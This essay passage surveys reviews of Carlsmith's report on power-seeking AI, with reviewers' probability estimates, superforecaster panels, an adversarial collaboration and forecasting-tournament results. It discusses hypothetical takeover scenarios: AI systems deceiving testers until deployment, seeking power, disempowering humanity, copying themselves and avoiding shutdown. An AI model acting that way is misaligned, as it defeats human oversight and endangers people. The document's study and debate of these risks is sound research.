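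Carlsmith's example from a real system is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because this helped them win. He concedes that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

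The experiment shows that a system can learn to control resources without any direct reward for doing so. It is much weaker evidence that a system trained to be helpful would try to take resources from people. Carlsmith's hypothesis covers only what to expect "in general and by default", and reviewers disagreed about how much that establishes. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for the hypothesis. He later argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that no existing defence makes the hypothesis strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

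Carlsmith distinguishes two standards of safety and limits his premises to the easier one. Under the stricter standard, a fully safe system would never seek power improperly in any physically possible situation, which he expects to be very hard to achieve. A system that is safe in practice only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and designers can help by limiting its abilities or controlling where people use it.

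### Six premises and a figure of 5%

The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column gives their product.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that are safe in practice are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
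| Some systems in use seek power improperly and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for the first premise on expert opinion, his own judgement and recent investigations at Open Philanthropy. The report contains no separate argument for the figure, so errors in the foundation's other forecasts carry over into this one. For the second premise, he thought that planning and strategic awareness would be useful for many jobs that people want AI to do. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do those jobs just as well.

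The third premise is about how hard safe systems are to build compared with unsafe ones. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, and he expected regulation and legal liability to make companies cautious. A system could still hide its faults by behaving well until people started using it, but only if it cared about being used, stood to gain enough from it and avoided detection. Companies might also knowingly use a risky system because it was profitable or because a competitor already had one.

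Damage would probably reach $1 trillion, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, only if people ignored or mishandled earlier, smaller incidents. Carlsmith calls these incidents "warning shots" and gives three reasons why they might not be enough. First, people can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. Punishing a system for lying, for example, may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at judging what they can get away with. Third, some developers may go ahead regardless. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments still haven't solved the problem. But he points out that people have held back from human cloning and limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than he would have predicted in 1950.

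Carlsmith loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Losing power to AI might not qualify if the systems in charge created a good world. He thought this unlikely, but admitted that he had not considered the sixth premise for long.

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises is about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six. He warned that the figure was unstable. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also pointed out that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who, like him, were strongly selected for worrying about it.

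In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the 40% for either the third or the fifth premise would be enough, as would small increases to several premises. He gave no new figures for the premises and no reason for the change. He has since left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

### How the foundation gathered reviews

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked every reviewer to summarise the argument, describe anything unclear or unconvincing, and give rough probabilities. Reviewers could keep their answers short and could email or call Carlsmith while they read. They sent the answers to Nick Beckstead, whom Carlsmith thanks for guiding the investigation. To help Carlsmith improve the next version, Beckstead planned to share the answers with him unless a reviewer asked him not to.

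Reviewers had less distance from the author than they would at a journal. Someone closely involved in the project collected the criticism, and most reviewers knew that Carlsmith would read it with their names attached. They also got detailed answers. For example, Carlsmith replied almost paragraph by paragraph to Aschenbrenner's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), dated 10 August.

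Carlsmith published the reviews, with his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He started with ten reviews, then added an eleventh in October 2022 and a twelfth in July 2023. Two of the twelve reviewers are anonymous. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

Carlsmith wrote only that Open Philanthropy had solicited reviews "from various sources", and gave no criteria for choosing the reviewers. The instructions to reviewers do not mention payment, so it is unclear whether they were paid. The foundation evidently did not choose only people who agreed with Carlsmith, since the list includes some of the most pessimistic and most sceptical people in the debate. Ben Garfinkel, who had also reviewed Davidson's growth report, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already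 commented on earlier stages of Carlsmith's work.

### What the twelve reviewers thought

The reviewers' estimates run from about one in five million to more than three in four. The table lists them from lowest to highest, using the summary that Carlsmith published with the reviews.

| Reviewer | Post or field at the time | Risk by 2070 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | Philosopher, Oxford | 0.00002% | Too little positive argument that AI would seek power; permanent loss of power very unlikely |
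| Anonymous | Academic computer scientist | under 0.001% | Neglects links between human misuse of AI and misaligned AI |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher, Oxford | 0.4% | Selecting for AI that doesn't seek power may prove easy |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics researcher | 0.5% | Competition and other AI would keep a rogue system in check |
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics, Pittsburgh | 2% | Building such systems at all may require understanding their goals |
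| Anonymous | Software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | Early warnings would prevent major failures |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher, Oxford | 3.5% | Major failures less likely; perhaps people ought to have given the systems power |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 9% | Treats decisions to use AI as too rational |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher, Illinois | 12% | Neglects the balance between safe and unsafe AI, and people handing over power voluntarily |
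| Eli Lifland | Forecaster | 30% | Should ask what it would take to reach safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecaster, Center on Long-Term Risk | 65% | AI will come sooner, and people will respond badly |
| Nate Soares | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 77% | AI will come sooner, and people would fail even if the technical problem were fairly easy |

Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5% and five gave estimates above it. The median is just under 3%, but three high estimates raise the mean to about 17%. Cotra, by contrast, heard almost exclusively from critics who thought AI would arrive sooner than she did. Soliciting reviews brought out sceptics who might not have written otherwise, as one would expect from titotal's account of motive.

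Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave totals of about 2%, for very different reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but his remaining figures imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment if someone does, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith. The engineer was 90% confident that such systems would be possible and thought people would almost certainly prevent a major failure. Slower progress in AI would therefore reassure Wallace much more than the engineer.

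One very low probability is also enough to make the total very low, whereas a high total requires a high probability for every premise. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1%. Changing only that figure in Carlsmith's calculation reduces the total from 5.1% to about 0.01%. Setting it to 100% instead raises the total only to about 13%.

### Competition among AI systems, and what counts as a system

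Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, thought society would correct a dangerous system fairly easily. He argued that society already restrains powerful agents whose aims he considered bad. China has 1.4 billion people and a huge military, but other countries keep it in check, and laws and markets restrain Amazon. A rogue AI would also face rivals, including other AI systems. Because it would depend on computers, a navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres. He concluded that catastrophe required either a sudden leap in ability or many systems deceiving people together for years.

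Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. People compete constantly and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He imagined several AI systems, each trying to increase clicks on a different website, that hold one another in check while people can no longer compete with any of them. Competition helps people only if they have reliable systems on their side, and if nobody has learned how to build reliable systems, everyone's systems will share the same fault.

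This is a good answer to the comparison with China, since a country is made up of people and depends on them. But it shows only that people might lose such a competition. Carlsmith himself put the chance of complete disempowerment at 40%, even if AI had already caused $1 trillion of damage. Aschenbrenner put it at 20%, so they differed by only a factor of two on the point they discussed at greatest length. Much of the rest of the gap between Aschenbrenner's 0.5% and Carlsmith's 5% came from the first and sixth premises. Aschenbrenner gave the first 25%, and he gave the sixth 50% because he thought the systems' values might be only slightly wrong or even better than ours.

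In his answers to Open Philanthropy's questions, Garfinkel asked what the "system" was. Thousands of people with different skills and many separate pieces of software developed the International Space Station. AI might do such work through a similar network of specialised programs, without any single planner. In that case, the history of institutions might be a better guide than the evolution of the human mind, and keeping people at certain points in the network would be a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith called this important and agreed that he would be more optimistic if power-seeking came only from the interaction of many parts. But he thought much of the useful thinking would still happen inside the parts, because programmers don't know how to write those abilities by hand.

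Garfinkel also didn't know what to picture when Carlsmith wrote that humanity would be disempowered. Extinction and persecution by a government of machines were clear cases to him, but he was unsure about a world run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith answered that he would count literal emulations of people as human, and accepted that some peaceful and consensual takeovers would be borderline cases. If the twelve people in the table imagined different outcomes, they were not all estimating the same probability.

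### Whether multiplying premises makes the risk look too small

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but thought its estimate of the risk was much too low. He objected in part to what critics call the multi-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a small number. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. In his review, Lifland made a related argument. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions that would make them confident of winning. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how the world could reach a position in which nobody would release a dangerous system.

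Whether a forecaster breaks catastrophe or survival into steps can change the estimate of risk, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Suppose a forecaster never goes above 80% on any single step. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe can't exceed 0.8^6, or about 26%. If survival requires six things to go right, the same limit applies to survival, so the estimate of catastrophe is at least about 74%.

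Another source of error is failing to update on earlier premises. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Judged separately, each premise has a 50% chance of being true. But anyone who accepts the first should suspect that AI is hard to control, and therefore assign higher probabilities to the other two.

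| Premise | Judged separately | Judged after accepting the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
| All three | 12.5% | 36.5% |

Lifland also thought that Carlsmith's structure made it hard to account for the number of organisations building AI. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of avoiding a disastrous release, the probability that all ten avoid one is only 35%. The true figure would probably be higher, because real developers copy one another and face the same regulators, so their chances are not independent. But a reader who pictures one typical developer will still underestimate the danger.

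Carlsmith had anticipated much of this in the report. He listed the failure to update and the reluctance to assign high probabilities as possible biases, and he accepted that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He defended his six premises by arguing that using fewer can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. The close match with his original 5% proves little, because he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

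Carlsmith told Lifland that asking how to reach a good future would be too broad, because it would bring in deliberate misuse of AI, dangers unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody releases a disempowering system. Lifland accepted that the other dangers were out of scope but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. His question is reasonable, since avoiding disaster until 2070 may require more than surviving the first few dangerous systems.

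Two reviewers' figures suggest how large the bias might be. Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4%, but he commented under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he gave the multi-stage fallacy as one reason for the difference. Splitting the argument into premises may therefore have lowered Garfinkel's figure several-fold and Kokotajlo's by about a third. It is hard to know whether their direct guesses were more accurate, because an intuition about the whole argument can be biased too.

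The structure cannot explain most of Carlsmith's disagreement with Soares. Soares also multiplied premises, using Carlsmith's three-premise version.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
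| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

The second and third rows account for nearly all of the difference. Soares thought a sufficiently capable AI could work out how to build microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human body and kill everyone at once. He thought the main obstacle was thinking well enough to do this, and that a small improvement in thinking could have an enormous effect, because a design that is 90% complete wouldn't do 90% of the damage.

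Carlsmith doubted that this was true of technology in general. The first powered aircraft flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and planes took years to become capable of crossing the Atlantic. He was more persuaded by Soares's remark that he could do things with 100,000 hours of trained programmers' work that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' work. Carlsmith also observed that stories of sudden takeover are harder to tell without microscopic machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. Rearranging the argument's premises would not resolve these disputes about technology.

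### Whether Open Philanthropy acted on the reviews

Thorstad later questioned the value of such reviews in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He recalled that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports. "Not all of the reviews were enthusiastic," he wrote, and the foundation had not always acted on them. He did not give examples.

More reviewers praised the writing in Carlsmith's report than agreed with its conclusion. Thorstad's estimate of the risk was about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost anything else on the subject, but he was least convinced by instrumental convergence, which is central to its argument.

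It is harder to judge whether the foundation acted on the reviews. It published the hostile ones beside the friendly ones, and Carlsmith answered many objections at length. One criticism, from Garfinkel, had a visible effect. He suggested that the six premises might have biased Carlsmith's answer downward, and Carlsmith said he was sympathetic and was thinking about how to address this. A similar survey for superforecasters in 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy, included a new question about the problem and referred readers to Soares.

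The report itself appears to have changed less. It still gives the original probabilities for all six premises, with the May 2022 note beside them. It also keeps the three-part definition of an APS system, although Garfinkel had suggested merging two of the parts. Carlsmith considered this suggestion but declined it because the shorter definition would include a program that can predict how to gain power but has no objectives of its own.

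He raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, further from those of most reviewers. The median of the first ten published reviews was 2%. He may have had good reasons for the revision, but he did not explain it or credit a reviewer, so it is not evidence that the reviews changed his mind.

Thorstad's remark is therefore partly right about this report. The reviews prompted published replies and improved a later survey, but no sceptical review visibly changed the report's argument. Thorstad may also have been thinking of grants, and nothing in the published exchange connects a review to a funding decision.

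### What an invitation adds, and what it leaves out

When reviewers answer the same questions, readers can see where they disagree. Only the separate probabilities show that Wallace doubted the timing, while the anonymous engineer doubted that major failures would follow. Independent critics seldom provide such figures. The author also replies to the reviewers, so they can learn whether an objection rests on a misunderstanding.

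The drawback of the questionnaire is that reviewers have to work with the author's categories. Garfinkel was uneasy about describing AI systems in terms of "objectives", but was still asked for the probability of premises that rely on them. Soares avoided the problem by using his own idea of a dangerous system. The anonymous computer scientist has no figure for the third premise and may have misread the sixth. The summary shows a reviewer's objection to the questions as a blank cell or a strange number.

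An independent critic can spend a year on instrumental convergence alone, but then has to find somewhere to publish the result. Thorstad recounts that an editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems, which are formal versions of the claim that power is useful for most goals. The editor thought the arguments it criticised were so poor that publishing a rebuttal might lend them legitimacy. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, asked Thorstad for his objections and published them under his name.

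That openness is evidence that fear of the foundation did not silence its critics, at least those it invited to respond. It is weaker evidence about uninvited critics, because an invitation itself gives people reason to believe that the funder will tolerate disagreement.

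## Forecasters paid to examine the case for AI risk

If doubters rarely answer long reports because they don't care enough about the subject, a funder can pay people with no stake in it to read the arguments. Three projects tried something like this in 2022 and 2023, all with superforecasters. Most superforecasters had earned that label by forecasting well on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years, so they had no record on questions about the end of the century.

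### Superforecasters review Carlsmith's report

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had 21 superforecasters answer almost the same questionnaire as Carlsmith's expert reviewers. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the exchange collapsed. Open Philanthropy put the contract at $231,000, or $11,000 per reviewer, but the money also had to cover the company's own work and a second set of forecasts about AGI, so reviewers presumably earned less. Their fees and hours are not public.

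Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. All 21 worked alone at first, in September 2022. The company then moved the questions to a platform where they and some other superforecasters could challenge one another. It collected final answers in May 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
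| Advanced, planning, strategically aware systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
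| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first half of Carlsmith's argument a higher probability than he did, and the second half a much lower one. Their first three estimates multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. They expected people to have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to make safe, but they also expected people to cope with the dangers.

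Carlsmith objected that the last premise is largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special skill. His objection is reasonable, but it explains little of the gap between his estimate and theirs, since replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their figures only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Good Judgment also asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from a direct estimate, which was Soares's complaint about the original report. The group's medians multiply to a fifth of its overall estimate. Medians can produce such a gap even if each forecaster is consistent, but some individual forecasters' answers have a gap too. One AI expert put the overall risk at 15% after giving probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. That forecaster may have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

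The deadline also affected the answers. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that losing control of it will cause human extinction or destroy most of humanity's potential by 2200. Together these answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, more than double their figure for 2070.

Carlsmith became only slightly more sceptical of his own view, because the written arguments had hardly moved him and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate the risk lower than he does. He accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, since higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him raise it. He also suspected that good forecasters are better at weighing considerations than at finding new ones, in which case their estimates could be better evidence than their arguments.

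Few people discussed the results. When Carlsmith announced them on the Effective Altruism Forum, he got three comments. One was an automatic summary, another corrected a mistake in the summary, and the third asked why nobody was paying more attention.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI.

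An ordinary forecasting contest works badly for such questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. A contest also can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. The organisers therefore offered participants money for making arguments that persuaded others, predicting nearer events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correctly guessing what other participants would answer.

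The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every potential cause of extinction in the tournament, but the gap was much larger for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

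It is unclear how much of that time participants spent on AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, described his experience in an essay that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59, and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey thought this spread the attempts at persuasion over too many questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He had one clear success, with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. This person became less doubtful after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who put causal reasoning into mathematical form. But McCluskey suspected that he had other, similar doubts that they never discussed.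 Another participant recalled hardly any arguing in their group.

The tournament is weak evidence about what happens when outsiders study the case for AI risk closely, because it gave participants a reason to persuade each other but little time to do it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy, partly to find out whether more time would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must first state each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

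The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained themselves well. They also chose 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy staff recommended the first concerned participants, and the organisers then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

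Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, the maximum paid, while the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and could attend three sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Pay and an invitation were evidently enough to get people who thought the danger remote to work on the question at length.

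Every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with someone from the other group. A moderator joined about 35 of these calls, in which both people summarised the opposing case and looked for questions that might settle the dispute.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
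| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than in Carlsmith's report. It meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people or almost no economy. A world where AI ruled billions of people would not have counted.

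Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave political and public reactions to AI as the reason, as GPT-4 had just come out and governments had started to respond. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the sceptics' case, a better grasp of how often other species survived the arrival of humans. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, leaving aside one who corrected a typing error. The debate therefore explains only part of an already small change.

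### The search for questions that would settle it

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate "cruxes", meaning questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For every crux, a participant gave the probability *c* that the event would happen and the risk *r*₁ if it did. The risk if it didn't, *r*₀, then follows from the participant's overall estimate *r*:

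*r* = *c* × *r*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₀

Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20%, gives an event a 35% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 28% if it happened. To be consistent, they must lower the estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't happen. A good crux has to be reasonably likely and change the estimate substantially.

One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have led the median sceptic to raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would barely have changed their estimate of the risk either way. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents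 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The arithmetic allowed few other results, so this one needn't count as a failure. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their present one. Confident sceptics will therefore always expect to learn little, even if events later prove them wrong.

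The two groups disagreed about the likelihood of the explosive growth that Davidson studied, but this did not explain their disagreement about risk. The concerned participants gave a 43% chance of a year with more than 15% growth before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. This was the most informative question for the concerned group. But even if such growth occurred, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.5%, compared with the concerned median of 26%.

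Several favourite topics of public debate had no value for the typical member of either group, including whether governments will require safety testing and whether American growth will average more than 4% until 2030. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, one of the top questions was whether respected researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would change theirs. Each group was thus waiting for its own members to change their minds, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is mostly sensible, since trusted peers would probably do so only if they had seen surprising evidence.

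The remaining disagreements were about how the world works in general. Sceptics started from the observation that things usually change slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about that last point. One suggested that anybody who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory, so the difference may come from the positions people were defending rather than their habits of thought. Another agreed but thought it didn't help the worried side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. This reader wrote that if such an argument fails to persuade smart people with good records, it probably isn't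 good enough. That inference is reasonable for short-range political forecasts, but for AI in 2100 it depends on whether the forecasters' skill carries over to such long-range questions.

### Did paid sceptics write arguments or give numbers?

Seventeen of Good Judgment's 21 reviewers allowed the company to publish their reviews. The reviewers had to consider each of Carlsmith's premises in turn, so their reviews count, at least formally, as replies of comparable depth. Carlsmith adjusted his view because the superforecasters' median estimates were lower than his, but the content of their reviews mostly did not change his mind.

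Alexander reacted to the tournament in the same way. He found the sceptical arguments McCluskey reported unimpressive, but still lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% out of respect for the panel's record.

In a closing survey, the sceptics in the 2023 project argued that extinction by 2100 would require many separate things to go wrong quickly, that nobody had shown why AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and that engineers would probably learn to control it. Carlsmith's report already discusses versions of most of these points, and several of his expert reviewers had made them in more detail.

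The survey also suggests that the two groups mostly understood each other, since each could summarise most of the other's case accurately. But a reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that *survival* requires many things to go right. Soares had used the same argument against Carlsmith's six premises. The omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant who made the argument. Still, a sceptic whose main point is that extinction requires many steps ought to have an answer to it.

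Thorstad estimated that a good critique takes about six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours. None of the three projects gave a sceptic that long to critique one report. The median sceptic in the collaboration worked 80 hours, divided among dozens of forecasts, online discussion and calls. Forecasters paid by the hour gave considered probabilities with short explanations, as the organisers had asked. Seven researchers at the institute wrote the project's long and careful document.

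### Technical knowledge and selection

Many readers who worry about AI dismiss the superforecasters' low numbers because they think superforecasters don't know enough about the technology. Alexander suspected that many people in the tournament had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety, a separate team of successful forecasters who were more worried about AI, had deeper technical expertise and had spent longer on the question.

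The objection applies to the tournament's experts too. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. The full expert group did include well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and general existential risk researchers.

Good Judgment labelled the AI experts on its panel, which allows a rough comparison with the non-experts. The experts' median estimate of the overall risk was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% among the eight non-experts who gave a single number. The experts disagreed more widely, since three of them put the risk at 5% or higher and three put it below one in ten million. These groups are too small to show much more than that technical knowledge doesn't automatically lead to alarm.

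Defenders of the superforecasters reply that selection explains why the experts are worried. People who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, while people who look into the idea and reject it work on something else. The organisers of the 2023 project deliberately picked participants for their expected estimates, and Open Philanthropy's staff recommended many of those on the worried side. The gap between 0.1% and 25% therefore doesn't show how opinion divides among informed people. But selection for strong views doesn't explain why so few participants changed their minds after weeks of discussion, unless it also favoured people who are hard to persuade.

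Both objections can be right. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI, and the experts may have been worried partly because the people around them were. The obvious remedy would be a panel of people who know machine learning well and were chosen without regard to their views on extinction, but none of the three projects assembled one.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

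| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this greatly overstates the experts' advantage because the questions aren't independent. All four depend on how fast the same kind of system improves. The results are still evidence that the experts had a better sense of the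 pace of AI, though even they gave the gold medal less than one chance in ten.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes, compared with the 0.32 million the superforecasters had expected and the 0.60 million the experts had expected. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

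The institute also checked whether participants who forecast the short term more accurately were more or less worried about the long term, and found no meaningful correlation for any of the risks. This removes the most natural reason for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is that better forecasters tend to give lower estimates, but it doesn't support the experts' 3% either.

The superforecasters' mistakes about the pace of AI matter less because pace was not their main disagreement with the experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to estimate the risk of extinction assuming that AGI exists by 2070, and their median rose from 0.38% to 1%. Accepting that AI was coming much sooner would therefore have raised the median superforecaster's estimate from about an eighth of the median expert's to a third. The rest of the gap concerned what AI would do once it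 arrived, which can't be settled by benchmark scores.

Superforecasters also seem to have stayed calm. In a METR survey published in August 2025, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 0.15%. METR asked for intuitive impressions rather than worked-out forecasts, and the participants differed from the 2022 group, so the two figures can't show a trend.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project also resolve in 2030, including the one about systems that copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If that one resolves yes, it would be the first result to test the sceptics' views on how AI behaves as well as how fast it advances. By their own forecasts, it should raise their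 estimate of the risk about tenfold.

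## A prize contest for changing the funder's mind

In 2022 and 2023, two foundations, the second of which was Open Philanthropy, offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds about AI. With a prize, a funder pays only for finished arguments that it values, rather than paying forecasters by the hour whether or not they find anything useful.

### The Future Fund's million-dollar offer

The FTX Future Fund, which also started the superforecaster review of Carlsmith's report, made the first offer. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) promised between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier collected the expert reviews of Carlsmith's report, supplied the probabilities for entrants to challenge.

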